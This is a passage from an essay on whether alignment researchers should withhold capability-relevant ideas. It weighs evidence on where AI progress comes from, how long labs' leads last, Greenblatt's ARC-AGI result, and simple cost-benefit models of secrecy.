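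### Is capabilities research an efficient market?

Some critics of secrecy in the alignment community have compared capabilities research to an efficient market, where prices already reflect what traders know and nobody can profit from public news. Far more people work on capabilities than on alignment. They build on each other's results, and they quickly learn from experiments when they are wrong. If a simple idea would make models much better, one of them should have used it by now. The critics mainly argued that alignment researchers should keep fewer secrets and become more efficient too, but their comparison also implies that an alignment researcher will rarely find a good capability idea that everyone else has missed.

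*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supports the point about quick feedback. AI researchers use the same scores to judge a system and to improve it, so they can make a change, check the score and try again. One consequence is that AI's capabilities advance faster than anyone's understanding of them. In medicine, practical and ethical limits prevent researchers from repeatedly adjusting a treatment to raise a score.

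That consequence also limits the argument, because researchers who work this way should be very good at finding changes that soon raise a score and worse at finding ideas that need years of thought to produce results. They can even be slow to find ideas that are easy to test, as they were with chain-of-thought prompting.

LessWrong users have argued about a historical case that is harder to explain on the market view, the founding of information theory in the 1940s by Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs. Shannon showed that every communication channel has a capacity, measured in bits, and can carry any kind of message with almost no errors if the message's information content is below that capacity. Before him, most engineers assumed that different kinds of messages needed different kinds of equipment. One participant thought nobody else was close to this discovery. By contrast,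 several groups were working towards the transistor, another Bell Labs invention, because they all knew there was a problem to solve.

Another participant replied that Ralph Hartley had published a paper in 1928 on the transmission of information. Shannon was also probably among the first hundred people who had to send encrypted messages over noisy lines, where a single error can turn the whole message into nonsense. On this view, he solved the problem first because he met it early, and someone else would soon have solved it.

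The market for ideas is probably least efficient where few people have noticed a problem, and alignment researchers spend much of their time on questions that the rest of the field ignored for years. So the efficient-market argument doesn't rule out their having a distinctive insight. But Shannon's case isn't very encouraging for outsiders, since he worked at a leading industrial laboratory.

### Where the large gains came from

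By an older estimate, university researchers produced perhaps 80 percent of the insights behind AI's capabilities at the time. This suggests that people outside companies can have important ideas, although a university researcher who works on neural networks every day isn't much of an outsider.

The results of such counts depend on who publishes. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) traced the techniques used in language models to the papers that first introduced them, then checked which of the ten largest publicly documented models had adopted each one. This separates having an idea from using it, but it credits whoever publishes first. If a company secretly uses an idea for two years before a university group publishes it, the university gets the credit. The problem gets worse as the labs publish less.

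Counting ideas also treats them all as equally important. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to measure how much each idea contributed. They started from an existing estimate that better algorithms made language-model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then removed modern features from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most features improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten.

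Two other changes mattered more, because their value grew with the amount of compute. The first was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. The second was the switch from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and data to Hoffmann's. Gundlach and colleagues estimated what each change was worth at the compute budgets of 2023:

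352 (transformers) × 3.7 (Hoffmann's rule) × 2.6 (the other ideas they counted) ≈ 3,400

Because the gains multiply, the way to compare their shares is to use logarithms:

ln(352 × 3.7) ÷ ln(3,400) ≈ 0.88

Two ideas account for about 88 percent of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017, and Hoffmann's team at DeepMind came up with the other idea. Neither idea came from alignment research, and both companies had a lot of hardware.

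The hardware probably mattered, because neither idea looks as important in small experiments. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Hoffmann's rule had hardly any advantage over Kaplan's in the range that Kaplan's team tested. Someone who could train only small models would have found that transformers were better, but not how much better, and might have seen no reason to change Kaplan's rule.

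This strongly supports Gao's view that the scarce thing is knowing which ideas work. An outsider can have the right idea but lack the compute to show that it works. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that some methods may make small models worse but large models better. The labs could miss these too, since they test many ideas on small models first. A theorist who could recognize such a method by reasoning alone would be very valuable to them, but no alignment researcher is known to have done this.

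The estimates are uncertain. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on extending trends a very long way. Small errors in the LSTM trend would change the result a lot, and a factor of about 6.5 remains unexplained. The study also measures only how efficiently developers train a model to predict text, which leaves out most of the areas in which alignment researchers have contributed, such as teaching the model to follow instructions and training it with AI feedback.

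Some useful ideas also take much less hardware to find. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists the training innovations in two leading open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, and in the models they were based on. It estimates how much compute each innovation's inventors used in their original experiments. For some innovations, the amount was negligible or the original paper didn't give enough information to calculate it.

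DeepSeek-V3 also shows that a company can make up for a shortage of hardware with good ideas. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), DeepSeek trained it in 2.788 million processor hours. Meta used 30.84 million hours, about 11 times as many, on better processors to train a version of Llama 3.1 that performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, but the company described several ways of saving compute, including using only some of the network's parameters for each token and doing less precise arithmetic where precision matters less.

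DeepSeek, an outsider to the American labs, had good ideas about efficiency. We can't tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic already had them, because they don't publish their methods. Meta evidently hadn't used them all, so at least one very large company lacked some of the ideas an outsider could offer.

### How long does a lab's lead last?

If the labs had many important ideas that nobody else could find, their models should stay ahead for years. OpenAI's lead with o1 was much shorter. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, matched several of its scores.

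R1 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters. *How far behind are open models?* uses results from 17 benchmarks to measure how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. Epoch AI has made its own estimates with an index that combines many benchmarks, and its *Open-weight models* gives separate figures for some skills.

| Comparison | Lag of open-weight models |
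|---|---|
| R1 behind o1-preview, January 2025 | 4.3 months |
| Epoch AI's index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Public benchmarks, 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks, 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that developers of open-weight models partly train for the public ones, and the lag in real work may be longer still. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but R1 was less useful than its high benchmark scores suggested. They think newer open-weight models, such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the same programming tasks as the leading closed models. *How far behind are open models?* found that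 the lag had grown since R1, so open-weight models may have become more useful without catching up.

Even if these figures are right, a short lag in results need not mean a short lag in ideas. Suppose that a lab thinks of a new training method and spends 12 months turning it into a product. On the day of the release, a rival works out roughly what the lab must have done. It releases its own version 4 months later. The lag in ideas is then:

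lag in results + leader's development time − follower's development time

4 + 12 − 4 = 12 months

The numbers are invented, but there are good reasons to expect followers to be faster. By releasing o1, OpenAI showed its rivals that training a model to reason at length was worthwhile. It also published a chart showing that o1's score in a mathematics contest rose steadily each time the compute it used to answer was multiplied. Rivals learned which direction to take, which Gao considered the scarce kind of knowledge, even though they didn't learn exactly how OpenAI had trained the model. A follower can also train a model on the answers of a competitor's model, and so copy some of its abilities without understanding how the competitor produced them.

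A company can also be further behind in results than in ideas. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". If a company can't get enough chips, its models will fall behind even if its researchers know how to build better ones.

These comparisons are also between large companies, so DeepSeek's success in matching o1-preview is little evidence of what a theorist at a nonprofit could have done. It does suggest how soon others would have found an idea that an alignment researcher gave to just one lab. Once that lab released a model using the idea, competitors with enough researchers and chips could probably match the result in months rather than decades.

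Outsiders may sometimes not notice that the labs have learned something. In an essay published by Forethought (2026), a research group that studies very rapid AI progress, James Tillman distinguished two ways a model can benefit from more time to think. If an early reasoning model never wrote more than 100,000 tokens about one problem during training, it would gain from writing up to about 100,000 tokens when answering a question, but no more. A newer model trained with the same limit might keep improving at a million tokens or a billion. Tillman thinks that o1 and R1 had the first ability and that the labs began to master the second only within the past year. He calls the difference mostly invisible to outsiders, who don't know how much compute the labs used for each task in training.

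If Tillman is right, the labs have made an important advance that benchmark scores alone don't reveal. He worked this out from public evidence, so outsiders can sometimes see where the labs are going. But to tell the labs something new, he would have had to describe the advance before they began to use it.

### Six days on ARC-AGI

The best case for outsiders is a June 2024 result on ARC-AGI by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet designed to test whether a system can solve unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

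ARC-AGI had held up remarkably well against language models. The best score in the first competition, in 2020, was 20 percent, and by early 2024 the record had risen only to 33 percent. Greenblatt reached about 50 percent on the public test set using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was about a month old. *ARC-AGI post*, a podcast version of his account, describes the main steps:

1. Greenblatt's prompt gave GPT-4o examples of very careful step-by-step reasoning about such puzzles.
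2. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 Python programs for each new puzzle, each of them a guess at the rule.
3. Greenblatt's system ran the programs on the puzzle's example pairs and used the results to choose among them.

The method works because checking a rule is much easier than finding it. If each program had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, 100 programs would include a correct one only about 10 percent of the time:

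1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.10

With 8,000 programs, the chance would be over 99.9 percent. But real guesses aren't independent, since a model may repeat the same mistake about a puzzle thousands of times. So Greenblatt also improved the prompts and the way he represented the grids as text. Redwood Research published his account, in which he says getting to 50 percent took about six days of work.

The comparison with earlier records isn't entirely fair. The 33 percent came from a competition with hidden puzzles and a strict limit on compute, and Greenblatt used far more compute than the rules allowed. Others had already done better on the public puzzles, which may also have been in GPT-4o's training data. But ARC Prize, which runs the competition, then tested his method on puzzles that weren't public. It scored 43 percent with 2,048 programs per puzzle and came first on the organization's new leaderboard.

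Greenblatt's safety work seems to have helped. He had recently been getting another model, Claude 3 Opus, to reason at the edge of its abilities, and he thought this experience might give him an advantage. His colleague Buck Shlegeris encouraged him by saying that Greenblatt could surely beat the record with language models. Both men judged well what an existing model could do, but they relied on practical experience with such models and didn't need a theory of agents or their goals.

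The basic method was already known. In 2021, OpenAI trained verifiers to choose among many candidate solutions, and in 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode solved programming problems by writing huge numbers of programs and discarding those that failed the example tests. Greenblatt saw that this method would work on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o and put in the effort to do it. The model was so new that nobody else had had much time to try.

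Other people soon built on Greenblatt's work. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, which describes a later winning entry, credits his post with raising the question of whether existing models could go further. OpenAI released o1 three months after his result, and ARC Prize called o1's reported results "extremely similar" to his approach because o1's accuracy also improved with more compute. But OpenAI had almost certainly been working on o1 before Greenblatt began, so it probably didn't get the idea from him.

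By the end of 2024, OpenAI had achieved a much higher score with o3, the successor to o1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* concluded that giving GPT-4 more compute could not have produced such results. Greenblatt had shown that more compute and a clever search could take a similar model part of the way. OpenAI got further by training a model to reason, which required a lab's resources.

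The episode is evidence that outsiders can contribute something to capabilities, since one safety researcher with access to a commercial model made progress on a famous benchmark in less than a week. But OpenAI lost nothing by not thinking of the method first, because it was already developing a better one.

### Would a lab take up the idea?

An outsider with a new idea still has to get a lab to use it. Gao thought this was very difficult for people without a visible record of being right, because everyone already has their own plan for building AGI and is busy persuading others. He thought experimental evidence could overcome this, and Greenblatt had that kind of evidence in a score that other people could see, so he didn't have to persuade anyone that his method was promising.

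Another LessWrong dialogue contains a reply to this argument. One participant agreed that most machine-learning researchers ignore obscure theory, but worried about a few pioneers, far ahead of the field, who know what they are missing and search for it. The participant compared them to an engineer who wants to build the first rocket while everyone else is reading about faster trains. If the rocket needs heat-resistant tiles, the engineer will look through obscure papers on heat-resistant materials until one is useful.

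The other main participant, who had assumed that nobody would pay attention, was largely persuaded. They worked on how minds form abstractions, a topic with very little technical research. A pioneer who wanted such a theory would have few other papers to read and could probably recognize its value after a few days' thought, without any impressive demonstration.

This is a reasonable account of how an idea could reach a lab without a famous author or a benchmark score. But it requires a pioneer who understands the problem well enough to recognize the solution, and such a person may be close to solving it anyway. There is also little evidence that labs have taken up alignment theory this way. Sutskever's short remark persuaded Amodei about scaling, but Sutskever was a leading deep learning researcher, and the remark matched what Amodei had already seen. Fu and colleagues used Anthropic's work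 on induction heads when they designed H3, but that work described real networks and included experiments they could repeat.

The participant who studied abstraction also guessed that publishing 95 percent of the ideas needed for something might cut the average time before an unconnected group built it by about 10 percent. Publishing all of the ideas without an impressive demonstration might cut it by about 20 percent. These are one person's guesses, but they show why it matters how long others would otherwise have taken. A 20 percent cut saves less than three months if the wait would have been a year, but two years if it would have been ten, even though almost everyone ignored the work.

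This participant also thought that a team able to solve alignment would understand intelligence well enough to build AGI easily. If so, the team wouldn't need a lab to listen to it. Another participant asked whether such a team could afford enough compute to keep up with a lab spending billions of dollars. Better ideas might reduce the cost, but it was unclear whether by enough. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable ideas of the past decade gave the largest benefits to developers with the most compute, which makes the objection about compute a serious one.

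### Private research and AI researchers

The labs' advantage may now extend to alignment. Tan (2026), in *Notes*, suggested in May that the labs probably have an "internal warehouse" of alignment science that they can never publish because it would reveal too much about post-training, the stage at which a lab turns a text-predicting model into a useful assistant. Tan thought this might explain why Anthropic had given so few details about how it shapes Claude's motivations.

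Tan was guessing, and the lack of detail could have other causes. But RLHF is part of post-training, so the two kinds of research plausibly overlap. If they do, some of the labs' alignment researchers have produced ideas that competitors would want. The same secrecy makes it harder for alignment researchers elsewhere to know what is new, even in the subject they know best.

The labs have also begun to use AI agents for parts of their own research. An agent can suggest a change to a model, write the code, run a small experiment and use the result to choose the next one. This makes ordinary ideas even easier to produce and test. If a lab can generate and test thousands of them, it has less reason to read an outsider's post about one more. An unusual way of thinking might become more valuable if it led to ideas that the agents wouldn't propose, or helped researchers decide which experiments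 should get the most compute.

Agents don't remove the need for compute, though. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares two simple models of AI progress. In the usual one, capability is the quality of the algorithms multiplied by the training compute:

C = A × T

The other model is an extreme case in which better algorithms help only until they make full use of the available compute. Suppose T is 10 and AI researchers improve A from 5 to 100. The usual model predicts that capability (C) will rise 20 times. In the extreme case it only doubles, because improving A beyond 10 doesn't help without more compute. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but past progress in algorithms has mostly favoured large-scale training.

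Alignment researchers outside the labs can use commercial AI agents too. They can now test many more ideas than Kwa's team could in 2022, and may find out sooner which of their supposed insights don't work. But if Tillman is right that the newest models' answers keep improving as they use more compute on a question, the labs can get better answers by spending more on compute. His example is a company using 10^24 operations to look for a more efficient learning algorithm. A frontier lab could afford that much compute, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, but most nonprofits couldn't.

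## How good would the ideas have to be to justify secrecy?

An alignment researcher could have a real insight into capabilities and still do more good by publishing, because secrecy slows alignment research too. Greenblatt put rough numbers on this trade-off in the 2024 dispute about publishing. He thought more than ten times as many people were directly trying to build AGI or improve capabilities as were trying to improve safety. If the two groups are equally able, capabilities research would speed up by less than 10 percent even if every safety researcher switched to it full-time. Safety research would slow by far more if they all stayed in safety but stopped publishing, and this halved their pace.

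The 50 percent was only a supposition, but the comparison's other assumptions favor secrecy. Christiano guessed that 10 percent more people working on capabilities would speed up progress by only about 3 percent, because extra researchers get in each other's way and need compute. Safety researchers should help much less, since they aren't trying to improve capabilities. If they made up 10 percent of the field and never worried about helping capabilities, he expected them to speed up progress by less than 1 percent.

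Greenblatt made his argument conditional on safety researchers not being much better at capabilities than capabilities researchers are. Anyone who holds the strong reading would deny this, so the question is how much better safety researchers would have to be to justify secrecy.

### A simple model

A rough formula for how much safety research speeds up capabilities is:

speed-up = ratio of researchers × useful share × quality multiplier

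The ratio is the number of safety researchers for each capabilities researcher. The useful share is the part of their output that helps capabilities at all. The quality multiplier is how valuable that part is compared with the same amount of ordinary capabilities research. With Greenblatt's ratio and an invented share of 5 percent, the speed-up is:

0.1 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.5%, if their ideas are as good as anyone's

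0.1 × 0.05 × 10 = 5%, if their ideas are ten times as valuable

Accidental help affects the useful share, while distinctive insight would affect the multiplier. An idea should count only for the time it saves, so Ana's method would add very little because its lead is only two months.

Whether 5 percent is enough to justify secrecy depends on how bad it is to speed up capabilities. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, a forum post by someone new to the field, quotes an estimate by Christiano. He guessed that speeding up capabilities by a month does about ten times as much harm as speeding up safety research by a month does good, because faster AI also leaves less time for everything else that might reduce the risk. Over a year, a 5 percent speed-up brings capabilities forward by 0.6 months. That is as bad as losing 6 months of safety research, which is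 exactly what secrecy would cost if it halved the pace:

12 × 0.05 × 10 = 6

12 × 0.5 = 6

On these assumptions, alignment researchers' capability ideas would have to be ten times as valuable as other people's for the benefits of general secrecy to equal its harms. If their ideas were only as valuable as other people's, secrecy would do ten times as much harm as good.

The answer also depends on whom you count as a researcher. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* gives an older estimate of about 300 capabilities researchers for each AGI safety researcher across machine learning. It also says that about 7 of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees were on the scalable alignment team.

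| Safety to capabilities | Speed-up, multiplier of 1 | Speed-up, multiplier of 10 | Multiplier needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.5% | 5% | 10 |
| 7 to 400 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 57 |
| 1 to 300 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 300 |

The bottom row overstates how hard it is to justify secrecy. Most people in machine learning aren't trying to build AGI, so an alignment researcher could easily be worth many of them without being better than an ordinary researcher at OpenAI. Counts of safety researchers also vary. *Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki page, cites a 2025 count of about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety and an estimate of several thousand people working on major AI risks, including some at the large labs and universities.

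The formula leaves out money. A safety method that makes a product sell better can attract investment even if it teaches other researchers nothing. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the critic who attributed $10 billion of AI investment to ChatGPT argued that it had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Such an effect could easily be larger than anything the formula measures. On the other hand, the formula wrongly assumes that labs take up every useful idea.

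It also leaves out safety-minded people who work on capabilities deliberately. Christiano thought nearly all the acceleration that safety people plausibly caused came from their willingness to spend money on larger models, especially GPT-3. Keeping alignment research secret wouldn't have prevented that spending.

Finally, one of Leake's critics pointed out that slower AI progress helps only if people do useful work in the meantime, and thought much less of that work would happen if everyone who worries about AI stopped publishing. If so, each month gained through secrecy would be less valuable.

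### Is it enough to be reasonably good?

Greenblatt was replying to Leake's remark that reasonably good ideas were enough for her argument. Leake thought it was a mistake to publish research that helped capabilities more than alignment, even if the effect was tiny, and that the size of the mistake didn't matter much. She applied this even to ideas that were already public, since drawing attention to them could spread them further.

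Nearly every alignment paper helps both safety and capabilities a little, so whether publishing does net good depends on the sizes of the two effects. With a multiplier of 1, the formula implies that a year of published safety research does as much harm as losing 0.6 months of safety research. If publishing saves the field 6 months, the benefit is much larger than the harm. Publishing would do net harm only if stopping it slowed safety research by less than 5 percent.

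Leake could accept this calculation and change the inputs. Besides having a low opinion of published alignment work, she thought that alignment needs more years of work done in sequence than capabilities does. Someone who agrees might put the harm of a month's acceleration at 100 times the benefit of a month of safety research, in place of Christiano's 10. A multiplier of 1 would then be enough to justify secrecy even if it halved the pace of safety research:

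0.1 × 0.05 × 1 × 100 = 0.5

So she is right that her case doesn't require special insight, but it does require either having a low opinion of current alignment research or valuing delay very highly, and most of her critics did neither.

She made some exceptions. One reply in the thread, apparently hers, said research on what goal to give an AI tends to be good to publish, and listed decision theory and several branches of agent foundations as examples. Another participant objected that studying agency would also help capabilities. This objection is serious if the strong reading is correct, because the special insight is supposed to come from thinking about agency. The work she was happiest to see published would then be some of the most dangerous.

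### One rare idea

Even if the average result does little to advance AI capabilities, a single result could advance them a lot. If one result in a thousand would bring AGI much closer and the rest are harmless, researchers would lose little by keeping that one secret and publishing the others, but it would be hard to know which one to keep secret.

Kwa's very rough estimate for MIRI's mindset shows how hard this is. In the discussion of his year there, he gave a 15 percent chance that the mindset was useful. If it was, he thought it had a 15 percent chance of spreading if the team was careful, and a 50 percent chance if the team talked to lots of people but didn't publish. He had earlier thought it 45 percent likely to be useful. Multiplying these gives the chance that the mindset was both useful and spread:

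| Chance that it is useful | If the team is careful | If the team talks to many people |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (later estimate) | about 2% | about 8% |
| 45% (earlier estimate) | about 7% | about 22% |

He wasn't sure what to compare the mindset with, but suggested starting from how often ways of thinking spread from small fields to large ones.

The team had feared that its members were too inexperienced to have much chance of a big success in alignment, but that sharing their ideas might carry a 15 percent chance of greatly helping capabilities whether they succeeded or not. In that case, the project could easily do more harm than good.

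Even the lower estimate could justify a lot of caution. Suppose that a useful mindset would bring AGI forward by a month once it spread. Talking to many people instead of being careful raises the chance of this by 5.25 percentage points. Using Christiano's factor of 10, the expected harm is:

0.0525 × 1 month × 10 ≈ 0.5 months

That is half a month of the whole field's safety research, more than a few junior researchers could expect to add by working faster.

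Kwa nevertheless thought the team should have shared more, because it had too little evidence for its belief in the mindset. This lack of evidence is also a good reason to distrust the calculation, since any group that thinks highly of its own ideas could assume a 15 percent chance of a breakthrough and get the same answer. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of sharing. If the mindset was as good for alignment as for capabilities, other alignment researchers would have benefited from it before OpenAI did. And if the mindset was useless, as Kwa thought 85 percent likely, the team suffered the drawbacks of secrecy for no benefit.

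The team also had options between silence and publication. One member suggested working publicly until the results became impressive, then going private. A reader objected that the earlier results would still contain the information. The answer was that machine learning researchers don't work out everything they could in theory, so holding back the first impressive paper would probably prevent most of the harm. That might work for a specific method but less well for a way of thinking, which, as the team member acknowledged, people can pick up from conversation.

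### Ideas that others will have to find

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, has a simpler rule for single ideas, which he described in the discussion of *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried*, a 2023 essay by LessWrong user 307th. He doesn't publish ideas that would be important if true and that people would necessarily discover on the way to AGI. Someone else will publish them eventually, and then he can discuss them freely. In the meantime he can keep thinking about them.

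His post *"Endgame safety" for AGI* answers the objection that other alignment researchers may need the idea now. Suppose Byrnes knows X, which anyone building AGI will need, and a colleague could use X to find Y, an important idea for alignment. Byrnes says the colleague should work on something else until X becomes public. If a lab discovers X and keeps it secret, its own safety team can look for Y, and the lab will have more time to be careful because its competitors don't know X.

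A hypothetical timetable shows when this works. Suppose others will discover X in 3 years if Byrnes says nothing. AGI might arrive 5 years after X becomes public, or it might take 8 years whatever he does, because it needs better hardware.

| What AGI is waiting for | Byrnes's choice | AGI arrives | Years to work on Y | Years for other alignment work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Publish now | Year 5 | 5 | 5 |
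| X | Hold back | Year 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Hardware | Publish now | Year 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Hardware | Hold back | Year 8 | 5 | 8 |

If X is the bottleneck for AGI, holding back is clearly better, because work on Y gets 5 years either way and all other alignment work gets 3 more. If hardware is the bottleneck, holding back doesn't delay AGI, and work on Y loses 3 years. That could be a serious loss, because Byrnes himself argues that conceptual research takes years and that hiring more people can't speed it up much.

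Byrnes's rule fits his view that the world already has far more than enough compute for AGI but doesn't yet know how to build it. 307th thought human-level AI would need a lot more compute than existed in 2023. Their disagreement about secrecy is therefore partly a disagreement about what is still needed to build AGI.

The rule has the most effect for distinctive ideas. Keeping X secret gains at most a month if a lab will find it next month, but could gain much more if nobody else would find it for ten years. In that second case, though, it's also harder to be sure that X is correct and that nobody can build AGI without it. Byrnes says his opinions on how people will build AGI are "either wrong or infohazards" (dangerous information), and by not publishing them he gives up a chance to find out which.

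*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI safety company Conjecture, offers some historical support for holding back. It argues that chain-of-thought prompting took a few years to spread beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon, and that this drastically slowed progress. But the delay was closer to a year and a half, and secrecy didn't cause it, because the method was public all along. Publishing an idea without strong evidence for it may therefore do little harm.

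307th thinks secrecy does much more harm than good. Individuals who withhold their work can only slow AI down, since most of the field will carry on. Secrecy also leads alignment researchers to avoid promising topics, stop talking freely to each other and lose contact with the people building the most advanced systems. 307th also argues that nobody can work out how to build an aligned general intelligence without learning how to build a general intelligence. If that's right, the ideas people would keep quiet about under Byrnes's rule are often the ones alignment research most needs.

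Byrnes agreed that these downsides were real, including the risk that the unpublished part of someone's work might be essential to alignment. But he thought the essay went too far in the other direction. He argued that some actions bring AGI much closer for almost no gain in safety, and that people who refuse to consider timelines won't recognize them. He prefers to decide case by case, although he finds it stressful and expects never to know whether he decided correctly.

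Secrecy also affects people who have nothing worth hiding. The post that quotes Christiano's estimate, *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, urged readers to assess each publication for possible harm and to consult someone more experienced. Neel Nanda replied that newcomers wildly overestimate the harm their work could do, and that the anxiety drives some of them out of the field. The post's author later agreed, saying that they had been too new to judge which research was dangerous and that their determination never to help capabilities, even slightly or indirectly, had held back their own progress. Another commenter thought the alignment field had done serious damage by speeding up AI, but agreed with Nanda about beginners and worried mainly about people who had spent years in the field and made real headway on the broader problems of AGI.
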